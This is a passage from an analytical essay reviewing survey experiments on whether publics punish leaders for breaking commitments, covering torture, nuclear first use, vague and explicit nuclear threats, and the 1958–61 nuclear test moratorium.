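The vote question makes this experiment more relevant to a leader's political fate than the surveys on support for torture. It still doesn't isolate P, because no group read about a government that handed over a prisoner without having signed a treaty. The government did best when the experts cleared it of wrongdoing, so respondents seem to reward compliance. But that government had been accused and then vindicated, which may have won it more sympathy than quiet compliance would have. The experiment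 also included no replies to the government's defences, whereas in a real scandal opposition politicians and human rights groups would dispute them within hours.

In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) report a September 2024 survey that asked about 2,800 Americans how far the United States should punish a foreign country accused of invading its neighbour or of imprisoning and killing members of the opposition. The foreign government declined to comment, denied the charge, called the law obsolete, or said that special circumstances justified its actions. Some respondents then read a reply from United Nations experts.

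Denials reduced support for punishment, and appeals to special circumstances reduced it more. Calling the law obsolete made no clear difference. The United Nations could cancel out the effect of a denial by confirming the facts, but it recovered only about a third of the support lost to an appeal to special circumstances. About 300 foreign policy and defence officials from nine countries responded in much the same way as the American public, although only 2 percent of those the researchers approached on LinkedIn agreed to take part.

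These respondents were judging foreign governments, and they may be harder or easier to persuade about their own. But the most effective excuse, special circumstances, is one that a leader who has broken a promise of restraint can nearly always offer. The president in Levy and colleagues' study, who went to war after citing new information, was in effect offering it. An outside body can establish that a government tortured a prisoner or moved its troops, but it is much less able to settle whether an emergency justified the act, because people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

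The Bush administration's experience was similarly mixed. Morse and Pratt note that foreign support for its war on terror fell sharply between 2002 and 2004, that 14 countries had withdrawn troops from the coalition in Iraq by early 2005, and that American policy on prisoners later moved back towards the law. At home, Bush won re-election about six months after the Abu Ghraib photographs appeared. Neither outcome shows how the torture itself affected support, since many foreigners opposed the war in Iraq and American voters had many other issues to consider. The foreigners whose support Bush had lost also could not vote him out.

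### Countries where legal appeals backfire

Most of these studies surveyed Americans, who may not be typical. Chilton and Linos bring together experiments from other countries. In the table, a positive number means respondents moved towards the position that international law or the United Nations supports, and a negative number means they moved away from it.

| Country | Subject | Shift (points) |
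|---|---|---|
| India | Own government's repression of an opposition group | +8 |
| Argentina | The same | 0 |
| Israel | The same | −4 |
| United States | Limits on the entry of refugees | +9 |
| India | The same | +5 |
| Australia | The same | +3, not significant |
| Turkey | Taking in more refugees | −6 |
| Pakistan | Women's rights, with United Nations backing | +11 |

The first three rows come from a 2019 study by Lupu and Wallace and are closer to P than anything in the American torture surveys. Respondents judged their own government for repressing an opposition group, and only some were told that this violated international law. The government's action was the same in both cases, so the difference in their judgments reflects the breach. The breach reduced support for the government in India, made no difference in Argentina, and seems to have increased support in Israel.

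A negative penalty, where voters reward a leader for defying an international rule, reverses the usual argument because signing up to the rule gives the leader something to defy. Chilton and Linos attribute the Israeli result to the politics of the conflict with the Palestinians. People who think international bodies treat their country unfairly may take an accusation from such a body as a sign that their government is standing up for them.

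Something similar seems to have happened in Turkey, which hosts more refugees than any other country. When Cope and Crabtree told some respondents that international law required Turkey to take in more refugees, support for doing so fell. The backlash was concentrated among less educated supporters of the ruling party. They would also be more directly affected than Americans answering a question about refugees, because another few thousand refugees would be arriving in their towns.

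Support in Kyrgyzstan for an investigation by the International Criminal Court was 10 points lower when the investigation would take place in the country than when it would be abroad. Respondents liked international law less when it applied to them, much as Kenyans did in the regions where the accused politicians were popular. Surveys that ask about international law in the abstract will therefore tend to overstate how much people want their own government to obey it. The Kyrgyz result is sometimes counted as another case of backlash, but respondents were not turning against international law merely because someone mentioned it.

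Few of the studies outside the United States concern torture or war, and no other country has had experiments on a wide range of topics. Results may differ between countries partly because researchers recruited respondents differently. One Indian study used Mechanical Turk, for example, while research in Pakistan used face-to-face interviews. Even so, the differences between countries make it hard to speak of a single penalty for breaking international rules.

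Leaders may also respond to the law differently from their voters. In Pakistan, elites became much more supportive of women's rights proposals when they learned that the United Nations backed them. Among members of the German parliament, information about violations most influenced those who already considered international law legitimate, a group that spanned the political spectrum. A torture ban could thus restrain a government through its members' own beliefs, even if the public would forgive a breach.

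The broadest evidence on public opinion about the laws of war outside the United States comes from surveys that the International Committee of the Red Cross conducted in eleven countries in 1999. Wallace found that respondents who knew more about the laws of war were about 5 points less supportive of wartime violence. Most of the difference concerned the abuse of prisoners, and knowing the rules was associated with only slightly less support for violence against civilians. This was not an experiment, and people who dislike violence may take more interest in the rules against it.

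## Nuclear weapons: whether voters would punish their use

The United States has repeatedly debated making a no-first-use pledge, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) notes that advocates argue such a pledge would make crises more stable, reduce hostility and help arms control. A rival might believe the pledge more readily if American voters would punish a president for breaking it.

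No published experiment appears to have tested whether voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Researchers have asked people in several countries whether they would support a nuclear strike, and have varied the target, the death toll and the attacking country, but not whether the leader had made such a promise. Their results are therefore mainly about D, the preference for acting when the leader has made no promise, rather than the penalty for breaking one.

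### Whether Americans regard nuclear weapons as forbidden

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that a "nuclear taboo" developed after 1945, so that most people find the use of nuclear weapons too abhorrent even to consider. Polls about the principle seem to support this view. Gelpi and Assaf, in *The Trump Taboo Test*, cite one from March 2004, when the war in Iraq was going badly. Sixty percent of Americans said that the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, 21 percent said that it should never use them, and only 18 percent would accept using them first.

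That question does not mention anything the country might lose by holding back. Press, Sagan and Valentino, in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), gave Americans a reason to want a nuclear strike. In their scenario, al-Qaeda was building an atomic bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and they varied how much better nuclear weapons would be at destroying the laboratory. Most people preferred conventional weapons when the two worked equally well, but reluctance to use nuclear weapons fell sharply when they worked better. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their military usefulness.

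If so, D depends partly on the military's estimate of what each weapon can do, and voters have to rely on the government for that estimate. But people also consider whether a weapon is acceptable. In another survey experiment, which compared several kinds of weapon including nuclear ones, respondents often preferred an operation that used a weapon they found acceptable, even when an operation using a weapon they disliked would have been more effective or less deadly.

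In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran that posed the choice the American government believed it faced with Japan in 1945. The United States could launch a ground assault on Tehran, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop an atomic bomb on an Iranian city.

According to a summary by Sagan, 60 percent of respondents approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the same share approved of one that would kill 2 million. Sixty-seven percent preferred a conventional bombing attack that would kill 100,000. The larger death toll seems to have led some respondents to see the victims as complicit or deserving of punishment, which made the attack easier to justify. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that support for protecting civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".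 Republicans and older people were more willing to use the bomb.

War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* took these results as bad news for anyone who expected the public to hold back Donald Trump, who had recently threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". Majority support for the strike isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a president who refrained might have been even more popular.

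### Approving of a strike and preferring one

In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), Schwartz measured approval and preference separately. In July 2021, about 900 Americans read a version of the Iran scenario in which either the United States or Israel was considering the strike. In the scenario, the war had already destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities and air force, but Iran would not surrender. The attacker would deliberately target a city with the bomb, killing an expected 100,000 civilians. The table gives the results for an American strike.

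| Question | Share in favour of the strike |
|---|---|
| Would you rather launch the strike or withdraw all soldiers? | About one-third |
| Would you rather launch the strike or continue the ground war? | 40.1% |
| Would you approve if the decision was made to launch it? | 53.7% |

So at least 13% of respondents would have chosen the ground war but would approve of the bombing if it went ahead. Schwartz suggests that approval may be more relevant to policy, because leaders probably care less about what the public would have wanted beforehand.

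A president deciding whether to strike would also want to know how popular continuing the ground war would be, but nobody asked respondents whether they would approve of that decision. We can estimate a range from the roughly 60 percent who preferred the ground war. If all of them would approve of continuing it and nobody else would, D is 54 minus 60, or −6. But people who wanted the strike might also approve of holding back. If they did so to the same extent as people who wanted the ground war approved of the strike, approval for holding back would be about 73.5 percent and D would be about −20. In both cases, the strike would have been less popular than holding back, even though a majority approved of it.

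Sagan and Valentino's earlier survey probably had a different result. Schwartz notes that they found no significant difference between the share of respondents who preferred the strike and the share who approved of it. Around half of their respondents or more may therefore have preferred the strike, and D may have been above zero. Schwartz suggests that the norm against nuclear use may have strengthened between the two surveys.

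These percentages may also be unstable. In another of Schwartz's experiments, based on *Atomic Aversion* and run in June 2021, about 800 Americans read that a nuclear strike had destroyed an Islamic State atomic weapons laboratory and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. Among those told that the United States had launched the strike, 53.8 percent approved. When Schwartz repeated the scenario that December, 62.9 percent did. With about 200 people in each group, a difference of 9 points is near the limit of what chance would produce, but a researcher who had run only one survey would not have known that approval could shift that much.

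The December experiment, with just over 900 Americans, comes closer to measuring D because some respondents read that the United States had destroyed the laboratory with conventional weapons. Of those, 72.8 percent approved, 10 points more than for the nuclear strike, with a margin of error of between 8 and 9 points. Americans therefore seem to penalize a president for using nuclear weapons when conventional ones would do. The penalty is modest for something that is supposed to be unthinkable, and a president who could plausibly say that only a nuclear weapon would work might avoid it.

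### Other countries' publics

Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended this research to Britain, France and Israel in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). Schwartz reports that people there largely reasoned as Americans did, and that a majority, or close to it, would approve of a nuclear strike by their own government if it gave a military advantage or saved their soldiers' lives.

Schwartz's own experiments tested how people react when another country launches the strike. Americans approved of a French strike on the Islamic State laboratory as much as an American one (54.3 percent), and 48.9 percent approved of an Israeli strike on Iran, a drop of 5 points that could be chance. Approval fell to around 40 percent only when Russia or Pakistan destroyed the laboratory. American policymakers, by contrast, have long assumed that allies would recoil from an ally's nuclear strike. A National Security Council paper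 of 1950 warned that many more people abroad than at home would doubt the justice of a nuclear war.

In September 2021, Schwartz repeated the laboratory scenario with more than 650 people in India. Approval was about the same for an Indian strike (55.7 percent) and an American one (54.5 percent), and much lower for a Pakistani one. A government that broke a no-first-use pledge might therefore escape serious punishment from the public in friendly countries as well as its own. Schwartz had registered the opposite prediction before running the experiments.

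India's official doctrine, published in 2003, includes a no-first-use pledge, and a nuclear attack on a terrorist laboratory would be hard to reconcile with it. Yet Indians approved of one about as much as Americans did, whose government has made no such pledge. This is weak evidence about the promise penalty, P, because the story did not mention the pledge, many respondents may not have known of it, and Indians and Americans differ in many other ways.

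### How the questions affect the answers

The Iran scenario gives respondents only two options, both terrible. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery objected that this was unrealistic, since a country losing soldiers in a ground war can also stop fighting. Schwartz added the question about withdrawal partly in response, and support for the strike fell to about a third.

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, also reran a key question from the Iran study with variations. They concluded that Americans strongly believe attacking civilians is wrong and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Respondents were much less likely to agree to bomb the city if the researchers first asked them to think about law and ethics. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, this happened whether or not respondents knew the law or agreed with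 the norm. People familiar with the Geneva Conventions were also less likely to approve, but they may differ from others in many other ways.

It is hard to say which version is closer to a real crisis, because a president's opponents would certainly bring up the law and supporters would bring up the 20,000 soldiers. Like the torture ban, a no-first-use pledge might lower support for a nuclear strike even among voters who don't care about consistency. Journalists would quote the pledge whenever a president considered using nuclear weapons first, and if a survey question about ethics can lower support for a strike, being reminded of the pledge might too.

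Schwartz defends the harsh scenarios by arguing that a norm is easy to uphold when breaking it offers no benefit. The American norm against torture, for example, faced its real test after the September 2001 attacks, and failed. The two pairs of researchers debated the matter in a 2020 exchange, Sagan, Valentino and colleagues' *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and agreed at least that they wanted to learn how to strengthen such norms rather than undermine them.

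Surveys about war crimes may themselves weaken the norms against them. In *Breaking Bad*, published online in 2020, Carpenter and colleagues found that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Presumably some people assume that a researcher would not ask whether to bomb a city if the law already forbade it. Telling people the results of earlier surveys could also increase support for war crimes, so a headline about the 60 percent who would accept 2 million deaths may lead more people to accept them.

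This problem is more serious for estimates of how many people support a strike than for comparisons between groups. If the question adds 5 points to approval of a nuclear strike in every group, the difference in approval between a president who had made a pledge and one who had not will stay the same. But D will be up to 5 points too high, and breaking the pledge would then look more tempting in an experiment than it is.

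Schwartz points out that neither Iran nor the Islamic State could have retaliated with nuclear weapons in these stories. People are more cautious when the enemy can. One study found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed being the first to use nuclear weapons against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. In another, Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO. Fear of retaliation lowers D even without a norm or a promise, so a no-first-use pledge is needed more when the enemy has no nuclear weapons.

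Other scholars doubt that this kind of research can explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) accepts that the surveys have produced impressive, if contested, evidence but argues that the theory behind them is flawed. Tannenwald argued that the taboo works through decision-makers' consciences and world opinion as well as through the public, and has since called it increasingly an elite phenomenon. That is reassuring only if elites think differently from voters, and they may not. Schwartz cites a comparison of 162 pairs of experiments, in which a change to the story moved elites and the public in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time.

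### What party leaders can change

If voters took their views on nuclear weapons from their party, a president could raise D simply by arguing for a strike. Gelpi and Assaf tested this using the case of Donald Trump, whose 2016 campaign broke with decades of agreement between the parties. He had said he would consider using nuclear weapons against the Islamic State (ISIS) and had spoken in favour of their spread to Japan and South Korea.

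In the week before the election, 1,567 American adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, each read a news story based on Trump's real statements. The story criticised the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, supported nuclear weapons for American allies, or suggested using them against ISIS. Half of the respondents read that Trump had made the statement, and half that Paul Evans, a fictional Republican Senate candidate, had made it. The speaker's name made no significant difference, so Gelpi and Assaf combined the two groups.

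The table shows how Republicans responded. For the Iran agreement, the comparison group read one of the other two stories. For every other item in the table, it read the story about Iran.

| Republicans' view | Comparison group | Read a Republican's statement on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| The Iran agreement made the world less safe | 57–63% | 78% |
| Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is very important | 77% | 57% |
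| Oppose the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons | 29% | 24% |
| The United States should be willing to use nuclear weapons first | 40% | 32% |
| Favour using nuclear weapons against ISIS | 44% | 43% |

Republicans followed their party on the Iran agreement, an ordinary partisan dispute, but not on using nuclear weapons. Democrats hardly reacted to any of the statements. Gelpi and Assaf conclude that people who support the norm against first use hold it firmly enough to resist their own party.

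With roughly 175 Republicans in each group, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the statement about ISIS could have raised support for a strike by as much as 9 points without the experiment detecting it. Respondents had also had months to hear Trump's views, and one more article might not change many minds. But they had heard plenty of criticism of the Iran agreement too, and the article about it still had a large effect.

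Republicans went on supporting the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but came to care less about stopping other countries from getting them. That drop in concern may be more relevant to pledges. A president's supporters might likewise still say that a no-first-use pledge was a good idea but give it less weight, which would reduce the penalty for breaking it.

These were also only statements. After a strike, a president's supporters would have to decide whether to defend it, and Schwartz's Iran results suggest that many people would accept a decision they had not wanted. In an unpublished 2022 study that Schwartz cites, however, statements by political leaders against using nuclear weapons reduced support for it. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a retrospective on Sagan and Valentino's work, also reports that attitudes can shift with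 the arguments people read in the press. A president who broke a pledge would therefore keep more support if the opposition stayed quiet.

### Explicit and vague nuclear threats

American presidents have usually preferred to leave their nuclear intentions unclear. Before the Gulf War of 1991, George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, without specifying the response. Officials call this policy "calculated ambiguity". In 2000 Sagan argued that the policy was dangerous because it could create a "commitment trap", in which an enemy ignores the warning and the president then feels obliged to use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for keeping commitments.

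Researchers in Prague tested the argument on 1,001 American adults recruited through the online platform Prolific. Respondents read a post by a fictional President Smith about intelligence that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. One version contained no threat. In another, Smith promised an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with "all military options" available. In the third, he explicitly threatened to strike back with nuclear weapons.

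Two days later in the story, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith then ordered either a nuclear or a non-nuclear military response. Unlike the president who backs down in most experiments on threats, Smith always used force.

When Smith responded without nuclear weapons, approval was about the same after the vague threat as after no threat, but significantly lower after the explicit one. After the vague threat, approval was significantly lower if Smith used nuclear weapons than if he did not. Neither threat made respondents more likely to want a nuclear strike.

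So a president who had threatened vaguely was not in a trap. To see what a trap would require, let T be the approval a president loses by making a nuclear threat and not carrying it out, and R any approval gained by carrying it out. With D as before, approval after using nuclear weapons, minus approval after not using them, is then

D + T + R

Public opinion pushes the president towards nuclear use only if this sum is above zero. After a vague threat, T was close to zero and the sum was negative. An explicit threat raises T, but T still has to outweigh D, the dislike of nuclear weapons. If D were −20, even a 16-point loss for backing down, as in Tomz's experiment, would not make the nuclear strike the more popular choice unless voters also gave the president more than 4 points of credit for carrying out the threat.

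Voters may have forgiven the vague threat because they missed the hint about nuclear weapons, or because they noticed it but did not regard it as a commitment. To find out, the researchers asked another 151 people how likely various responses were after either the vague threat or the explicit one. People rated nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat, and the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that people understand the hint but do not hold the president to it. This is plausible, but with about 75 people in each group, the survey could have missed a difference of several points on its 100-point scale.

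The penalty for the explicit threat is more surprising, because respondents seem to have disliked the nuclear option, yet a president who threatened it and then chose something milder lost approval. Snyder and Borghard could not find this pattern in the historical record. Some of the loss may be a belligerence cost, meaning disapproval of the threat itself. If the rest is a penalty for inconsistency, voters can punish a leader for breaking a commitment even when they prefer what the leader did instead.

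The researchers point out that a president who wrongly expects voters to punish a bluff could still fall into Sagan's trap.

### What this implies for no-first-use pledges

A vague pledge of restraint may bind a leader as little as a vague threat does. A president who had called nuclear weapons "a last resort" could use them and say that the last resort had arrived. That defence would not be available to a president who had said "we will never use nuclear weapons first". Levy and colleagues' suggestion that respondents understood a promise to stay out of a war as "not at this time" is consistent with this.

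But the North Korea experiment tested threats, and its result may not hold for promises of restraint. Smith's conventional attack may itself have been overwhelming and devastating, in which case he arguably did what he had vaguely threatened to do. A nuclear strike would break a promise of restraint far more conspicuously, however loosely the president had phrased it. Voters might therefore punish a broken vague pledge more than they punish a vague bluff.

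Even clear pledges often have exceptions. Under its doctrine, India reserves the right to answer a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons, so its pledge might not have applied if the attack on Okinawa had been on Indian forces. Such an exception makes the promise easier to keep, but it also lets a leader argue about whether the promise applies.

In the North Korea experiment and in Schwartz's Iran survey, D was probably negative, so voters would punish a leader for breaking a pledge mostly because they disliked the strike. A case like the original Iran study is more dangerous. If 60 percent of voters would approve only of the strike and 40 percent only of holding back, D would be +20, the same as for the invented hawkish public, and a 12-point penalty would be too small to protect the pledge.

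Existing experiments don't establish whether the penalty for a broken nuclear pledge would be larger or smaller than 12 points. It might be much larger because the breach would be so grave and visible, or smaller because a president would break the pledge only in a terrible emergency and could cite that emergency as new information.

The North Korea experiment would need only a small change to do so. Researchers could replace the threats with either an explicit pledge never to use nuclear weapons first or a vague statement of reluctance, and keep the version in which the president makes no commitment. Since President Smith then uses either nuclear or conventional weapons, the comparisons would give D, P and K for both wordings. The study would ideally include two enemies, one with nuclear weapons and one without, because fear of retaliation could otherwise hide the effect of the promise.

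Some American politicians would rather not depend on voters to enforce restraint. In 2019, the Program for Public Consultation (2019) at the University of Maryland reported that members of Congress were trying to require congressional approval before a president could use nuclear weapons first. Under such a law, a president would have to persuade a majority of legislators before striking first, when support is likely to be lower than it would be afterward.

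## Arms limits that governments ended: the nuclear test moratorium and later treaty withdrawals

No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so no country has broken a no-first-use pledge. But governments have ended limits on testing and building weapons, sometimes while pollsters were asking about those limits. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 comes closest to a pure restraint pledge. For almost three years neither the United States nor the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion, although no treaty banned testing and, formally, only their own public statements held them back.

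### A promise that shrank

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to start negotiating a test ban on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year from that date, with the suspension renewable each year if there was progress. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but not the suspension, and Soviet tests continued until 3 November. Eisenhower therefore had grounds for dropping his promise within days of its taking effect. His *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* said that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation, but that the country would continue the suspension "for the time being".

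The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the bombs, disliked the suspension because it delayed work on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower overruled them in 1959 and, as Time reported, extended the suspension by two months, to the end of December. By November it had become an issue in party politics. Time's *Nuclear Test Debate* reports that Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, called for new underground tests, which would produce no fallout, while the Democratic senator Hubert Humphrey wanted another year without tests.

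At the end of December Eisenhower let the voluntary one-year moratorium on nuclear tests expire. The United States now considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", but it would announce any tests in advance. It would also continue weapons research in the laboratory.

The Soviet Union had set its own condition. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, from the State Department's records for 1961–63, Moscow publicly maintained that any American nuclear explosion would free it to resume testing. Each government thus had a way to end the moratorium and blame the other.

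John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, wanted a test ban and was reluctant to resume testing. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a dissertation on American opinion and nuclear arms control, records that Eisenhower advised him to start testing again and that Kennedy approved detailed preparations but held off. In mid-1961 his defence secretary, McNamara, recommended preparing to resume, arguing that the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty on tolerable terms (*Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*).

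The Soviets were further along in preparing to test. According to an estimate given at a later American meeting and printed in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, they had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring and designing new weapons since 1958. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. It set off the first explosion within two days and about 45 more in the next two months.

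Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, but the Soviets rejected it. The United States began underground tests that September and atmospheric tests in the spring of 1962.

The moratorium covered only nuclear explosions, so both governments could make almost all the preparations for a test without breaking their word. Voters had no way to react until a test took place. When the Soviets resumed testing, their press and radio at first did not report it.

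### What Americans wanted while it lasted

Americans' views on testing depended heavily on what they thought the Soviets would do. In March 1955, when the National Opinion Research Center asked whether the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests, 80 percent said no and 15 percent said yes. In a follow-up question, 62 percent of those who had said no thought it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. Graham combines the answers and finds that about 15 percent of the public wanted the United States to stop in any case, 50 percent wanted it to stop only if everyone did, and 27 percent wanted to go on testing regardless.

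We can turn these figures into D by assuming, as with torture, that people approve of the option they prefer and not of the other. If the United States would be stopping alone, D is 80 minus 15, or +65. If the Soviets would stop too, D is 27 minus 65, or −38. The 103-point swing comes entirely from whether the Soviets also stop. Real approval wouldn't match preferences so exactly, and the first question didn't specify that the Soviets would keep testing, though most people probably assumed so. Even half that swing would be more than four times the 12-point penalty that Levy and colleagues found for breaking a promise of peace.

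Much later, the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* listed ten polls from 1957 to 1994 as evidence that the public had consistently wanted an end to testing. In nine, 61 to 85 percent of respondents were in favour. In the other, a Gallup poll of April 1958, only 28 percent thought that the United States should stop. This was the only poll of the ten whose question was plainly about the United States stopping by itself. The coalition was campaigning for a test ban, but its list is fairly good evidence that the public wanted a shared limit rather than a unilateral one.

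Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed that the United States take the lead in stopping large hydrogen bomb tests, and Eisenhower attacked the idea as unilateral. Graham argues that Stevenson presented a popular policy in its unpopular form by failing to stress that the Soviets would have to stop too. This may not have hurt him much, since Eisenhower won with 58 percent of the vote and only 17 percent of people in a Minnesota poll called the tests a major election issue.

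The moratorium fell between the two cases, because the Soviets had stopped testing but had signed nothing and accepted no inspectors. The table shows how opinion moved. The April 1958 figures are from the coalition, the July 1963 figures are from Harris (1963), *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, and the rest are from Graham. Where Graham describes a result only by category, the table gives the range that the category covers.

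| Date | Sample | Question in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | National | Should the US stop testing? | 28% yes, 60% no |
| March 1960 | Minnesota | Is it a good idea to start tests again this year? | 28% good, 51% poor |
| January 1961 | Minnesota | With no treaty signed, should the US resume? | 50–69% yes |
| June 1961 | National | Should the US resume now? | 50–69% yes |
| July 1961 | Minnesota | With no treaty signed, should the US resume? | 50–69% yes |
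| *September 1961* | | *Both countries resume* | |
| September 1961 | Minnesota | Do you approve of the US resuming after Russia did? | 89% approve |
| November 1961 | National | Should the US test in the atmosphere? | More against than for |
| March 1962 | National | Should the US test in the atmosphere? | 60–69% yes |
| July 1963 | National | Do you approve of Kennedy's 1961 decision to test? | 82% approve, 10% oppose |

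So at least half of Americans wanted to resume testing before the Soviets did. A year earlier, however, half of Minnesotans polled had thought new tests were a poor idea. The talks had gone badly in the meantime. The last serious round under Eisenhower ended in 1960, after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

The wording of the questions may also explain part of the change. In March 1960 the Minnesota pollsters began by asking people to name advantages and disadvantages of testing, which would have reminded them of fallout. In January 1961 they told people that the United States had stopped testing in the hope of a treaty, and that "no treaty has yet been signed". One state's opinion is also weak evidence of national opinion. In November 1961, when more Americans opposed atmospheric tests than supported them, Iowans favoured them by 55 percent to 32.

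The national poll of June 1961 is the most useful because Gallup reminded respondents that each country had "voluntarily agreed not to conduct any tests" and that no permanent agreement had followed. They then said that the United States should resume testing. Their answer is closer to the net gain from breaking the pledge, D − P − K, than to D alone, and it was positive. But Gallup's wording also gave them an excuse for resuming, and the only American promise still in force by then was to announce tests beforehand, which the United States could have kept while resuming them.

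Few people seem to have thought of new tests as a question of keeping a promise. When the Minnesota pollsters asked in 1960 about the disadvantages of new tests, three times as many people mentioned fallout as mentioned losing allies or the trust and goodwill of other countries.

In March 1960 the public, at least in Minnesota, preferred restraint even though Eisenhower had already declared the country free to test. In the first half of 1961 it preferred testing, but Kennedy held back. Fear of being punished for a broken promise does not explain what either president did. Opinion still mattered to Kennedy's administration, as Graham finds that its senior members believed the public had to see the United States working for a comprehensive ban. American intelligence also expected any new explosions, whatever their declared purpose, to set off a Soviet propaganda campaign and a walkout from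 the talks in Geneva. It thought Moscow, too, would probably put off open testing for a while to avoid weakening its case against the United States. Both governments therefore had a reason not to test first that had little to do with their own voters.

### Whether Kennedy gained or lost

Kennedy had a better excuse for testing than almost any leader who ends a restraint. In *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the White House blamed a "unilateral decision" by the Soviets, which it said left the United States to decide what its own interests required. Voters supported new American tests. The 89 percent approval in Minnesota slightly overstates what people wanted, since the pollsters asked about a decision already taken, and Schwartz's work on nuclear strikes suggests that people approve of decisions they would not have made. But Gallup also found that month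 that majorities in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles favored new tests.

Two years later, approval had hardly declined. When Harris asked people why, 45 percent of the public said that the United States had to stay ahead of Russia, and 13 percent said that it had no other choice. Of the 10 percent who opposed the decision, some worried about health and some thought that the country had enough bombs. Only 3 percent of the public gave a reason related to the broken restraint, saying that two wrongs don't make a right.

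This does not mean that P is zero for promises about weapons, because by September 1961 there was hardly an American promise left to break. It does suggest that when a pledge depends on a rival's restraint, the public stops holding its leaders to it almost as soon as the rival abandons that restraint. Chu's experiments about prisoners of war would also lead us to expect this.

It is harder to say whether the decision made Kennedy more popular overall. Time's *High Wire Act* puts his Gallup approval at 71 percent in July 1961 and 79 percent the following March, and credits the rise to the crisis over Berlin, where the Soviets were threatening the Western position. The tests came in the middle of that crisis, so no one can separate the two effects. The decision did not visibly hurt his approval. Holding back had not visibly hurt it either, since 71 percent is a high rating for a president who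 was refusing to do what at least half the public wanted.

Approval ratings are a poor way to measure this anyway. Kennedy's highest rating, 83 percent, came right after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. His lowest, according to Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings*, was 56 percent in September 1963, the month the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. A Harris poll that July had found 73 percent in favour of a test ban, including 26 percent who attached conditions, mostly inspection or proof that Russia would keep its word. When Minnesotans said in August what would win or lose Kennedy votes in 1964, 10 percent named the treaty as a help and 1 percent as a harm, while 30 percent said civil rights would cost him votes.

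The decision to test in the atmosphere in 1962 was separate, and at first less popular. Public opinion moved from slightly against to clearly in favour within about four months. Graham thinks Kennedy gave way to the public, the weapons laboratories and the military. The timing could also mean that the public followed the president, or that both reacted to the same news. Time's *Decision to Test* reported that the Soviet series had included a blast of nearly 60 megatons and shown great improvements in the power of Soviet warheads for their weight, and that Kennedy moved towards his decision in light of those findings.

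Foreign governments were forgiving as well. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* (1962) told the White House that allies supported the new tests and that India, Indonesia and other non-aligned countries had reacted with more restraint than anticipated. Battle's reasons included that Moscow had broken the moratorium first and that the United States had made its decision reluctantly, so Kennedy's wait of several months seems to have helped abroad.

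In 1985 the positions were reversed. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own that August and invited the United States to do the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban* reported a Gallup poll from the following April in which 56 percent of Americans wanted to join the moratorium for as long as the Soviets kept it up, and 35 percent did not. President Reagan said that testing was vital to national security and continued it despite the public's 21-point preference for restraint. Because he had made no promise to stop, the poll provides unusually clean evidence on D.

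### Leaving a treaty by its own terms

The 1963 treaty let any member leave after three months' notice, and most arms control treaties have a similar clause. A leader who uses such a clause ends the restraint without breaking the agreement, and can truthfully tell voters that the country has kept its word. P should therefore be smaller for a withdrawal than for a violation, though voters who think of the treaty as just a promise not to build something may not notice the difference.

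In early February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which it and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. Washington had been accusing Russia of violations since 2014. Russia announced its own withdrawal a day after the United States did. That month the Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed Americans about the U.S. exit and about Russia more generally, as Smeltz describes in *Scholars vs the Public*.

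| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of leaving the INF Treaty | 72% support | 56% oppose | 74% oppose |
| Prefer to limit Russia's power | 46% | 50% | 66% |
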